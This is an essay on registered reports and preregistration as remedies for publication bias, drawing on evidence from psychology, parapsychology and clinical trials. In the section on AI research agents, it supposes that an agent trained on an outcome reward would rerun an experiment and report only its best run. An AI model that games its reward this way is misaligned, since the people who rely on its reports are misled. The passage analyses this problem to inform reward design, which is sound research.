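# Registered reports and preregistration as models for rewarding null results

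## How registered reports and preregistration work

A registered report is a scientific article that a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows its results. Reviewers judge the research question and the study plan, and if the editors accept the plan, they publish the finished study whatever the results. In preregistration, researchers file a time-stamped, read-only plan of their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they see the data, but no journal commits to publishing the study. Psychologists, medical researchers and economists have adopted one or both practices, largely because null results tend to go unpublished.

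A null result is a finding that does not support the hypothesis under test. It is informative only if the study could have detected the effect. If a drug trial with six patients finds no benefit, the drug may still work well, because a trial that small was unlikely to detect the benefit.

### Why null results go missing

Most journal articles are standard reports, which reviewers and editors assess after the results are known. Editors have tended to prefer clear, new, positive findings, so studies with positive results are more likely to be published. This is called publication bias. *Misaligned incentives in mental health research* (Baldwin, 2023) cites earlier work which found that journals published 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results but only 48% of those with negative results.

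*The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes a "results paradox". Scientists learn early not to let their hopes influence their data, but journals, funders and evaluation committees reward those who get favourable results. A researcher with a null result can, for example, leave it unpublished and move on to something more promising, or she can p-hack, which means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives a significant result. By convention, a result counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. A researcher who runs ten independent analyses on data containing no effect has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one "significant" finding. Real analyses of a single dataset overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still above 5%.

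Or she can HARK ("hypothesize after the results are known") by finding a pattern in the data, writing a hypothesis to fit it, and presenting the hypothesis as if she had made it beforehand. The test then means very little, because the data that suggested the idea could not have refuted it. None of this requires dishonesty. Reviewers who dislike a result can likewise usually find something wrong with the method that produced it, which Nosek and Lakens (2014), in *Registered Reports*, call CARKing, or "critiquing after the results are known".

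### What each arrangement promises

Trial registration is the earliest and weakest of these practices. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace the first registries to the 1960s, when medical researchers set them up to help recruit patients. Researchers did not begin designing registries to prevent the loss of null results until the mid-1980s. A registry entry is a public record that a trial exists, so outsiders can see if no article follows. A US law of 1997 was the first to require registration, ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and by 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors had made registration a condition of publication. Chambers and Tzavella point out that researchers can still register late, report selectively, or never publish.

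Preregistration puts the whole plan on record, analysis included. The researchers upload it to a repository such as the Open Science Framework, which dates the document and does not let them delete it. They get a fixed plan and no promise. Binney, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Practical routes to preregistration*, are frank about the limits. No expert reviews the plan, authors may depart from it at their own discretion, and few if any journals ask reviewers to compare the article with it. Authors can also keep a plan private, for up to four years on the Open Science Framework and indefinitely on a rival service, AsPredicted. So preregistration exposes p-hacking and HARKing to a reader who takes the trouble to look, and does little about publication bias, because an editor can turn down a preregistered null result as easily as any other. (Some journals publish study protocols as articles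 in their own right. That adds peer review, but generally still no commitment to print the results.)

Journals review a registered report twice. At Stage 1, reviewers assess the plan before the study begins. If the plan passes, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan. At Stage 2, reviewers assess the finished report. I would argue that the promise changes more for the author than the fixed plan does, because once she has it, a positive result no longer improves her chances of publication at that journal.

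### One study from plan to publication

In an invented example, a team of psychologists wants to know whether a short nap helps adults remember foreign words. Their Stage 1 manuscript contains an introduction, a hypothesis and a method, but no results. The team predicts that people who nap for half an hour after studying forty words will recall more of them the next morning than people who spend the half hour watching television.

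The team then has to say how many people it will test. It decides that a difference under 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how far scores spread) would be too small to matter. Binney and colleagues give the standard at *Cortex*, a neuroscience journal, as 90% power at a significance threshold of 0.02. The study must therefore have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations if it exists, and no more than a 2% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. For a two-sided comparison, that takes about 165 people in each group, compared with about 100 for the more usual 80% power at a threshold of 0.05.

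The manuscript also sets out outcome-neutral checks, which test whether the experiment worked regardless of whether the hypothesis is supported. Headbands that record brain activity must confirm that the nap group slept. Average recall must lie between 10% and 90%, since a test that is much too hard or too easy cannot reveal a difference between the groups. Both groups must also remember words they studied twice better than words they studied once. This effect is so well known that its absence would suggest a problem with the memory test.

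Reviewers then judge whether the hypothesis follows from the theory, whether another laboratory could repeat the study from the description alone, whether the plan leaves the authors free to choose among analyses later, and whether the assumed effect size is realistic. These criteria appear in much the same form in Chambers and Tzavella's advice to reviewers and in the *Guide for Reviewers* from PCI Registered Reports, a platform that reviews registered reports independently of any journal. In *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report*, Henderson and Chambers (2022) advise authors to specify even the order in which they will apply their rules for excluding participants, and to write any choice that depends on the data as an if-then statement.

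The team had planned an ordinary significance test, but a null result on that test would not show that the nap makes no difference. One reviewer therefore asks for an equivalence test as well, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of 0.4 standard deviations or more. Another objects that television may interfere with memory, so the comparison group will now rest quietly instead of watching it. With a standard report, reviewers would have raised both objections only after the team had spent its money.

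Some journals, including *Nature Human Behaviour* and *PLOS Biology*, also assess at this point whether the question is important, though PCI Registered Reports does not. Either policy fits the format as long as the editors apply it before the results exist.

The editors grant in-principle acceptance. The team registers the approved plan in a repository, either publicly or under a temporary embargo, and then begins collecting data. Halfway through, the headbands break and the manufacturer no longer sells them. The team writes to the editor before switching to another model, and will report the change in the article. Editors can also allow larger changes. Baldwin lost access to a dataset after in-principle acceptance, wrote a new plan using a similar dataset, and got it through review.

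The nap makes almost no difference, and the equivalence test rules out an effect of 0.4. The Stage 2 manuscript repeats the approved introduction and method, changed to the past tense, and adds results and a discussion. In a comparison it had not planned, the team also finds that the people who slept longest recalled the most. The team may report this under a separate heading such as "Exploratory analyses", with a suitable warning, but may not base the paper's main conclusion on it. Nosek and Lakens explain that the p-value loses its meaning in an exploratory analysis because nobody knows how many chances the researchers gave themselves to find a significant result. According to Chambers and Tzavella, almost all published registered reports contain some exploratory analysis, although critics sometimes complain that the format forbids it.

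### Grounds for rejection at Stage 2

In-principle acceptance is conditional. Nature Communications' *Expanding registered reports* (2022) lists three conditions: the authors followed the plan, the study passed the quality checks specified in advance, and the interpretation is defensible. Editors may reject a finished paper that does not meet all three.

- Undeclared departures from the plan. Had the team changed headbands without telling anyone, or dropped a planned analysis, the editors could withdraw their acceptance. Under the rules in PsychOpen's *Registered Reports*, such a paper may still be publishable in another form.
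- Failed outcome-neutral checks. If the headbands showed that the nap group lay awake, the null result would carry no information about naps. Henderson and Chambers expect outright rejection to be rare even here. More likely the editors would let the team redesign the study and put the new plan through Stage 1.
- Conclusions the data do not support. A team that tested word lists on adults cannot conclude that sleep is irrelevant to memory. Reviewers would most likely ask for a narrower claim first.

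The Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* adds one more ground for rejection, problems of clarity or style that the authors cannot fix. A paper can never be rejected for its result, for lack of novelty or for being inconclusive. Reviewers may not reopen the method either. If a reviewer spots a design flaw at Stage 2 that everybody missed at Stage 1, the authors will usually just discuss it as a limitation. Journals will therefore occasionally publish a study that their editors can see is weak. But if editors could reject papers for newly discovered flaws, they would find more flaws in papers with uninteresting results.

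### Origins and adoption

The idea behind registered reports is older than the name. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested that journals judge research on its procedures alone. In a 1974 lecture Martin Johnson, professor of parapsychology at Utrecht, proposed that no experimenter should start work until an editor had promised to publish the outcome. Johnson and a colleague then founded the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which from 1976 until the early 1990s gave priority to papers accepted before data collection, though mainstream science took no notice. Wiseman and colleagues call this a prototype because the journal had no second round of review and apparently did not keep the submitted plans, so nobody can now check whether authors followed them.

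The modern format dates from independent proposals in 2012 at *Cortex* and *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, and both journals began offering it in 2013. Chambers (2019), who had brought the idea to *Cortex*, counted three adopting journals at the end of 2013, 41 in 2016 and 154 in 2018. The total now exceeds 300. In June 2026 *Nature* opened the format to every discipline it covers, as its publisher announced in *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines* (2026). It had previously limited the format to cognitive neuroscience and the behavioural and social sciences. Many journals that accept registered reports may not have published any, however. Chambers and Tzavella found that only 81 of the 295 journals then accepting them had published a completed one.

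Authors who do use registered reports seem to fare well. Chambers and Tzavella report that editors at *Cortex* accept about 90% of registered reports at Stage 1 and all of them at Stage 2, against about 10% of regular articles. I would treat these numbers with caution because they are informal, one of the two authors edits registered reports at the journal, and the people who submit them may be unusually careful. Acceptance rates can also be much lower. For a 2014 special issue of *Social Psychology*, Nosek and Lakens received 36 preliminary proposals and accepted 14. And a Stage 2 rejection rate of zero could mean that authors kept faithfully to their plans or that reviewers barely checked.

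### The parallel with AI research agents

An AI research agent is an AI system that designs, runs and reports experiments with little human help. For example, an agent asked whether a new training method makes a language model better at arithmetic writes the code, runs the comparison and drafts the report. Developers can train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program or a person gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An outcome reward depends on the result obtained, such as how many points the new method adds to performance on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions).

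Such a reward works like a journal that prints only positive results. An agent that carefully tests a method and finds that it does not help gets no reward, just as if it had run no test. Suppose instead that the agent runs the comparison ten times from different random starting points and reports the best run. Even if the method is useless, that run will on average show a gain of about 1.5 standard deviations of the run-to-run noise, and a scorer who looks only at the reported gain will reward it. Training then makes selective reporting more common, whether or not anything in the system resembles an intention to deceive. The pressure could well be stronger than it is for a human author, because an agent may go through thousands of scored attempts, while the author hears from a few journals a year and has a reputation to protect. Chambers and Tzavella's remedy for journals is to judge the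 process and keep the evaluators blind to the outcome. A developer can try the same thing by scoring the agent's plan before it runs the experiment.

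## What registered reports did to null results in psychology

If accepting papers before the results exist protects null results, registered reports should contain more of them than standard reports do. Psychologists have now published enough registered reports to test this. Researchers who have compared the two agree that registered reports contain more null results, but their estimates of the difference vary considerably.

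### Registered reports against standard reports

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021), the best-known comparison, compared 71 registered reports published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 standard reports in psychology. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the standard reports and 44% of the registered reports.

That is a gap of 52 percentage points, but the two groups differ in more than their format. The random sample of psychology articles comes from different journals and subfields than the registered reports, and hypotheses may succeed more often in some subfields than in others. In her doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) addressed this by matching each of 170 registered reports with two standard reports similar in journal, date and topic. She recorded every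 hypothesis she could identify, not only the first, and calculated the share that the data supported. Thirty registered reports and 99 standard reports had no identifiable hypothesis, which left 140 and 241 for the analysis. On average, the data supported 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78% of those in a standard report.

With closer matching the gap shrinks to 32 points, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to the matching, because O'Mahony also counted differently. The first hypothesis in a standard report is often the one the authors built the article around, and they would be less likely to build it around one that failed. Minor hypotheses can fail without endangering publication. O'Mahony also counted partly supported hypotheses separately, whereas Scheel and colleagues counted them as positive results. The figure for registered reports is nearly the same in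 both studies (44% and 46%), so almost all the narrowing comes from the standard reports.

Allen and Mehler (2019), in *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond*, found even fewer positive results. Across 113 registered reports in psychology and biomedicine, the data failed to support 60.5% of clearly stated hypotheses (margin of error 54.7% to 66.1%), which leaves 39.5% positive. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, misreport the positive share as 49.5%.

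Allen and Mehler had no comparison group of their own, so they relied on earlier estimates that 5% to 20% of results in the ordinary literature are null. According to their *Correction* (2019), the estimates came from a study of negative results across many disciplines and a survey of p-values in leading science journals. Those estimates were based on different rules for what counts as a result, so the comparison is rough, and Allen and Mehler call it exploratory. But they also tested their figure against a deliberately generous 30%, and the excess of null results was still far too large to be chance.

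### How many positive results to expect

These counts do not settle which literature is the odd one out. Perhaps psychologists are very good at guessing, and registered reports attract hopeless hypotheses. Some simple arithmetic narrows the possibilities. Let π be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, P the power of the studies (the chance of detecting an effect that exists) and α the false-positive rate (the chance of a significant result when there is no effect). If researchers run one test per hypothesis and report all of them, then

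expected share of positive results = πP + (1 − π)α

The term πP covers true hypotheses that the studies detect, and (1 − π)α covers false hypotheses that pass by luck. Suppose psychologists test 100 hypotheses, half of them true, with 80% power and an α of 0.05. They detect 40 of the 50 real effects and get 2.5 false alarms, on average, from the other 50. That makes 42.5% positive results. Other combinations, all with α at 0.05, give these shares:

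| True hypotheses (π) | 50% power | 80% power | 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 24% | 26% |
| 50% | 28% | 43% | 48% |
| 75% | 39% | 61% | 69% |
| 100% | 50% | 80% | 90% |

As long as power is greater than α, the share rises with π and reaches its maximum, P, when every hypothesis is true. A literature with 96% positive results would therefore need at least 96% power, even if psychologists never tested a false hypothesis. The conventional target is 80%, and many studies miss it. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, apply the same reasoning to sports science, where an earlier survey had found that more than 80% of papers reported support for their hypotheses. At 80% power, researchers who tested only true hypotheses would still miss a fifth of the effects.

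The 44% positive rate in registered reports is much easier to explain. Solving the formula for π gives (0.44 − α) / (P − α). At 90% power and an α of 0.05, that is 0.39 / 0.85, or about 0.46, so slightly under half of the hypotheses would be true. Other assumptions change the estimate only a little. It rises to 0.52 with 80% power, and to 0.48 with 90% power and the stricter α of 0.02 that *Cortex* requires. The small sample matters more. With only 71 articles, the underlying rate of positive results could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 56%, which puts π between roughly a third and 0.6. Any value in that range is a believable success rate for researchers who test ideas without knowing the answer.

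The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many null results must be missing. Suppose researchers writing standard reports test equally good hypotheses with equally high power, never p-hack, and publish all their positive results. For 96% of published results to be positive, only about one null result in 30 can be published. If they instead try enough analyses to raise their false-positive rate to 40%, then 63% of all their results, published or not, are positive, and one null result in 14 can be published. But about a third of the positive findings are then false, compared with 6% without p-hacking. Both cases produce the same 96%, so a count of published positive results cannot show how much of that figure comes from p-hacking and how much from unpublished null results.

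Parapsychology provides an unusual check on this, because most scientists would put π at or very near zero. The formula then reduces to α, and an unbiased literature should contain about 5% significant results. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* published ordinary papers alongside its early registered reports. Wiseman and colleagues compared 131 hypotheses from its registered reports with 232 from the other papers. The two coders did not know which papers were registered reports, because an assistant had removed the identifying page and shuffled the papers. In the registered reports, 8.4% of the tests were significant, with a margin of error (4.0% to 16.8%) that includes the expected 5%, compared with 28.4% in the other papers.

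Neither the topic (extra-sensory perception or moving objects by thought) nor the year of publication explained the difference. Wiseman and colleagues nonetheless call their evidence circumstantial, because researchers chose whether to submit a plan in advance and the two sets of experiments may have differed in quality. The comparison is valuable mainly because the right answer is roughly known, which is not true of comparisons in mainstream psychology.

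### Preregistration on its own

If committing to a plan in advance were enough to get null results published, without expert review or a promise to publish, preregistered studies should also contain more null results.

Pick and colleagues know of only one study that has examined preregistration separately, by van den Akker and colleagues (2024). The team collected 193 psychology studies that had earned a badge or a cash prize for preregistration, leaving out registered reports. They paired each with a study from the same year that cited much of the same literature but had not been preregistered. The average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 against 116), and the extra power could have hidden a fall in false positives, but the team still found no difference after adjusting for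 sample size.

The comparison suggests that preregistration without a promise of publication leaves the share of null results among published studies about the same, as one would expect when editors still choose papers after seeing the results. It does not show that preregistration has no effect on p-hacking. Every study in both groups had been published, and the prize was open only to published work, so editors and authors could have screened out null results from both. The team also had to measure the two groups differently. For preregistered studies it looked up the result for each hypothesis in the plan, and for the others it counted nearly every result in the results section.

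Bennett and colleagues found a modest difference in sports science. Of 2,006 articles published in 2024, 201 were preregistered and 1,206 stated a hypothesis. The results fully supported the hypothesis in 45% of preregistered papers and in about 56% of the rest. The effect is negligible on the statistical scale they used. But the more relevant comparison for null results is the share of papers whose hypothesis got no support at all, which was nearly twice as high with preregistration (28.4%) as without (14.8%).

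Many of these preregistrations were weak, however. Of the 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis, 93 (69%) had registered either no hypothesis or a different one. Some authors may have changed their prediction after seeing the data. Others may have registered a clinical trial only because it was required, as it is by eight of the 19 journals, and filled in the form without making a prediction. Readers could not use these registrations to check the hypothesis in the article.

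Some widely cited studies seem to show a larger benefit from preregistration, including two that Wiseman and Watt (2026) describe in *Study preregistration*. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found 64% positive results in preregistered work and 79% in other work, and Toth and colleagues (2021) found 48% and 66%. But both teams counted registered reports as preregistered studies, which can mislead. If half of a set of preregistered studies were registered reports with 44% positive results and half were ordinary preregistrations with 69%, the overall rate would be 56.5%. That is 11.5 points below a rate of 68% in ordinary papers, but the registered reports would account for the whole drop. Van den Akker and colleagues wanted to reanalyse the two studies with the formats separated, but neither team had disclosed which articles it had coded. A developer who relied on the pooled figures might decide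 that an AI research agent only needs to file a time-stamped plan, and leave the rest of its reward tied to results.

One case on the other side is the registry that the Koestler Parapsychology Unit at Edinburgh has run since 2012, which does not promise publication. Its administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study, ask for changes to almost all of them, and post the accepted version on a public website. Researchers cannot withdraw or hide a plan once testing has begun. Wiseman and Watt found that 16% of the hypotheses in these studies had significant support, compared with 46.6% in non-preregistered papers from the same journals and years. They infer that registries work only when they involve serious scrutiny and full public access.

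This reading is plausible, but some of the gap may be ordinary publication bias. The registry invites researchers to send in their results whether or not they publish them, so the 16% can include studies that no journal printed, while the 46.6% comes entirely from published papers. Wiseman and Watt also did the coding themselves, and Watt co-founded the registry. Only 38 of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies had posted results, and the missing results may well be disproportionately null. Even so, an organization that checks plans carefully and then asks everyone for their results seems able to recover many null findings without a journal's help.

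### Other explanations for the gap

Registered reports could contain more null results for reasons unrelated to the removal of bias. Many are replications, which repeat an earlier study to see whether its finding holds up, and replications often fail. In Allen and Mehler's sample, the data failed to support 66.0% of the hypotheses in replications and 54.5% of those in new research. Removing every replication from the sample would raise the share of positive results only from about 40% to about 45%, still far below the 80% to 95% in the ordinary literature.

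Low power can also produce null results, but it is an unlikely explanation here because journals tend to require more power from registered reports than from other articles. Allen and Mehler mention that *Nature Human Behaviour* requires at least 95%. The difference also doesn't seem to come from articles that test two competing hypotheses, one of which has to fail. O'Mahony looked for such articles and found few competing hypotheses.

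A more serious possibility is that researchers use the format for riskier hypotheses. A researcher who half expects a null result has the most to gain from a promise to publish it, while someone confident of a striking finding may prefer the standard route because it is quicker. Registered reports would then have a lower π in the formula.

Differences in risk cannot explain all of the gap that Scheel and colleagues found, because even if every hypothesis were true (π = 1), standard reports would not reach 96% positive results at realistic levels of power. They could, in principle, explain O'Mahony's smaller gap, but only if standard reports were very well powered. With 90% power and an α of 0.05, her 78% for standard reports corresponds to a π of 0.86, and her 46% for registered reports to a π of 0.48. At 80% power, 97% of the hypotheses in standard reports would have to be true, and below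 78% power even 100% would not be enough. Pick and colleagues note that much published research is underpowered, so differences in risk probably account for only part of O'Mahony's gap.

Riskier hypotheses may be another explanation for the null results in registered reports, but the format may also encourage psychologists to test them. If a psychologist tests an idea only because publication is promised, and gets a null result, the format has produced an extra null result without removing bias. Whether that is welcome depends on the idea, since the same promise makes it safer to test something that nobody believes. Stage 1 reviewers have to screen out such proposals.

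Finally, the authors may be different. Allen and Mehler, writing from experience, warn that preregistration and registered reports can easily double the length of a project, so the format may attract people who are unusually patient or committed to reform. Such people might p-hack less in any format. O'Mahony compared authors' seniority, location and number per paper, and found few differences between the two kinds of article. That is mildly reassuring, but these measures don't capture how conscientious the authors are.

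### Quality ratings and the causal question

More null results would be less valuable if they came from worse studies, so Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 comparison articles. About half of the comparison articles had the same lead author as the registered report, and the rest covered a similar topic in the same journal at around the same time. Each reviewer read one article of each kind, in random order. According to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), reviewers first saw only the introduction, preliminary evidence and method of the last study in the article. They rated these on eight criteria before seeing the results, so their judgement of the method could not depend on whether the hypothesis had succeeded. They then read the results and discussion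 and rated seven more criteria, and gave four overall ratings after reading the title and abstract.

On average, registered reports scored higher on all 19 criteria. The advantage was large for the rigour of the method and analysis and for the overall quality of the paper. It was slight, and within the margin of error, for the novelty of the question and for whether the findings would inspire new research. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, which argues for registered reports in preclinical neuroscience, likewise describes the two formats as equal in novelty and creativity. These ratings give little support to the common worry that the format produces careful but dull research.

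Using comparison articles by the same lead authors is a sensible but partial answer to the objection that careful people choose registered reports. A researcher can still save her best-planned project for the format that rewards planning. Several members of the team also had ties to the Center for Open Science, which promotes registered reports. The team says that an observational study cannot settle the causal question and that someone should run a randomized trial.

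In a small sample of 12 registered and 12 standard reports, O'Mahony found signs of HARKing in some of the standard reports and none in the registered ones, though she wants to see this replicated. She also found that articles with more positive findings received more citations, even among registered reports. So even if a journal promises to publish a null result, the author may still be at a disadvantage later, when colleagues cite the paper less and a hiring committee counts the citations.

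The trial that Soderberg and colleagues wanted did get funding. Nosek (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, argued for randomizing the full format. HigherGov's *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format* lists a $750,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation, running from September 2022 to August 2026. But the project that now carries the grant number tests something narrower. In the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*, authors submit an ordinary manuscript, and the experiment begins only if reviewers ask for new data or analyses. The project then randomly assigns some authors to write a plan for the extra work, and they receive in-principle acceptance if the editors approve it. The others revise in the usual way.

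*Assessing the effects of a precommitment policy applied during peer review* (Haber, Errington and colleagues, 2024) explains that experiments on journals are difficult because editors are attached to their existing procedures, the logistics are awkward, the samples have to be large, and there are ethical problems to solve. It proposes that many journals run the same small trial and pool the data. In the pilot at seven journals, 24 manuscripts had entered the randomized comparison by the end of May 2025, and five had received a final decision. The pilot shows that the procedure works, but the sample is still far too small to estimate an effect.

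Even a successful trial would leave much of the causal question unanswered. Participating authors finish and write up their main study before receiving any promise, so the promise cannot affect which hypothesis they test or how they first analyse their data. The main outcome is the time from submission to decision, although the researchers will also record how often authors report null results. No randomized trial of the full format has yet reported results.

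In June 2026, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota presented *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports*, a scoping review (a survey of existing research). The evidence was limited but pointed towards better reporting of null results, more transparent methods and data, and higher study quality. Research was especially scarce on how authors produce registered reports and how reviewers assess them, and the benefits may depend on how well reviewers do their job.

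## What registration did to null results in medicine and economics

Preregistration is mostly voluntary in psychology, but medical researchers who run clinical trials have had little choice since 2005, because leading journals refuse to consider unregistered trials and US law also requires many researchers to register. Medicine therefore offers evidence on what happens when most of a field has to declare its plans.

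### How registration became compulsory

The 1997 US law applied to trials of experimental drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. *History, Policies, and Laws*, an official timeline, lists patients, doctors and researchers among the intended users of the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. When the registry opened in February 2000, it contained mainly studies funded by the National Institutes of Health, the US government agency that set it up.

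In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. ICMJE's *Is This Clinical Trial Fully Registered?* (2005) applied the rule to trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005. The policy quickly increased registration. According to *Clinical trial registration*, a 2007 review by the editors, ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the policy and 22,714 one month after it took effect.

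Because the editors had not asked for results, Congress passed a law in 2007 requiring sponsors of certain trials to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The results are normally due within a year of the trial's end, and sponsors who do not post them can be fined up to $10,000 a day.

ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, the current version of the editors' rule, still makes registration only "a condition of consideration for publication". Unlike in-principle acceptance, this rule lets an editor reject a trial because the drug had no effect.

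### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) provide striking evidence on registration in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They looked for every large trial (direct costs above $500,000 a year) that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012 to test a drug or dietary supplement against cardiovascular disease in adults. Fifty-five trials qualified. For each, they recalculated the effect on the primary outcome (the measure researchers name as the main test of the treatment) and called the result null if the 95% confidence interval included no difference.

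Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit, 12 were null and one showed harm. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, two (8%) showed a benefit, 22 were null and one showed harm. None of the earlier trials had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and all of the later ones had.

Kaplan and Irvin suspect that the earlier researchers measured many things and reported the most successful as the main result. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome, while every later paper did. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to report those benefits as the main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have been presented as successes, depending on whether the 12 include the two trials that succeeded on their primary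 outcome. That is close to the earlier rate of 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin went through several other explanations:

- Unpublished trials. Null trials might have gone missing in the early years. But the search turned up only ten unpublished trials, and even if all ten were early and null, 17 of 40 early trials (43%) would still have succeeded.
- Tougher comparisons. Beating another effective drug is harder than beating a placebo, but the share of trials using a placebo barely changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after).
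- Company money. Drug companies contributed funds or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. Their influence should have produced more positive results, if anything.
- Better-run trials. More precise measurement makes a real effect easier to detect, so it should also have raised the success rate.
- Fewer good drugs. Approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998. Kaplan and Irvin discount this because nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied and regulators had approved.

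The last answer is the least convincing. An approved treatment can still be unlikely to work for a new purpose, and the later trials included tests of an antibiotic, vitamin E and omega-3 fats against heart disease. The share of true hypotheses, a term in the formula used for psychology, may therefore have fallen.

Better background treatment could also explain the increase in null results. If patients in both groups already take drugs that prevent most heart attacks, a new drug has fewer left to prevent. Closer supervision is another possible explanation. Independent researchers initiated most of the trials before 2000, whereas institute staff were directly involved in nearly 80% of the later ones, which might have produced more null results with or without a registry.

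Many of the early trials on the paper's list used indirect measures such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which are often easier to change than rates of death or heart attack. Excluding all trials that used such measures leaves 7 successes in 14 trials before 2000 and 1 in 21 afterwards, so the choice of measure does not explain the fall. The funding dates fit less well with registration as the explanation. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist, and only one of those 18 showed a benefit. Registering partway through a trial could still have discouraged researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it could not have shaped the original plan.

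Mayor's news report in the *BMJ* was headlined *Transparency rules lead to large fall in positive trial results, analysis finds*, a causal claim that Kaplan and Irvin do not make. They say that the sample is small, that many things changed around 2000, and that the design does not allow causal conclusions.

### Registered and unregistered trials from the same years

Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same period avoids the problem of differing dates, but it creates another problem because unregistered trials tend to be smaller and to appear in less prominent journals.

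*Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,122 randomized trials from across medicine, all published in December 2012. Results were positive in 52.1% of the 593 registered trials and 60.9% of the 529 unregistered ones. After adjustment for sample size, funding and several design features, registered trials were 13% less likely to be positive (confidence interval 2% to 22%). The team concluded there was little evidence of a difference.

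Registration itself may explain little of even this small gap. Most of the registered trials were registered more than a month after they started, and this late registration was associated with almost the same reduction (12%) as timely registration (13%). A plan filed after data have started to come in should restrain researchers less, so the similarity suggests that careful researchers are more likely both to register their trials and to report null results. On the other hand, the team judged each trial by the primary outcome named in the article, which may differ from the one in the registry, so a registered trial counted as positive even if researchers had swapped a failed outcome for a successful one.

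In *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (2016), Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues compared registered with unregistered trials within each of 67 meta-analyses, each of which pooled trials of one treatment for one condition. Trials that had not been registered in time tended to show larger benefits. If the trials registered in time found that a drug cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, the other trials would typically have found a cut of about 35%. But only 74 of the 322 trials had been registered in time, and the margin of error just includes no difference. The unregistered trials were also smaller, and small trials often show larger effects anyway.

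Smaller studies disagree. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 89% of unregistered trials were favourable, compared with 64% of registered ones, but only 35 trials were unregistered. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, a 2026 review of exercise after knee replacement, also found smaller effects in trials registered in time. In acupuncture, *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found no real difference, with significant results in 53% of registered trials and 56% of unregistered ones. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (Rasmussen, Lee and Bero, 2009) found no real difference for new cancer drugs either.

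Registration seems to be associated with a modest reduction in positive results, perhaps ten percentage points or less, and some of that difference would probably exist without registration. The reduction is far smaller than Kaplan and Irvin's 49-point drop or the gaps between registered reports and standard reports in psychology.

### Switched outcomes

One reason for the weak effect is that registration only restrains researchers if somebody compares the article with the registry entry. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They listed the outcomes that each trial's researchers had specified before starting and looked for each one in the article. They accepted any change that the researchers openly declared, since there can be good reasons to change an outcome.

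Researchers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary outcomes in the 67 trials. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying that these were new. In 58 of the trials (87%), there were discrepancies that needed correcting.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to declare changed outcomes, but some editors did not seem to accept it. Editors at the *New England Journal* said they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report, and editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect the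 main results.

A discrepancy does not necessarily hide a null result. Trials in the *New England Journal* correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes, so the problems there were mostly with secondary outcomes, and COMPare did not test whether the switches favoured positive findings. An earlier review that the team cites has better evidence on this. Across 27 studies, a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, and in the eight studies that checked, switching favoured significant results in half the trials. The rate varies by field. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a review from November 2026, cites an analysis of cancer trials that found switching in 18%.

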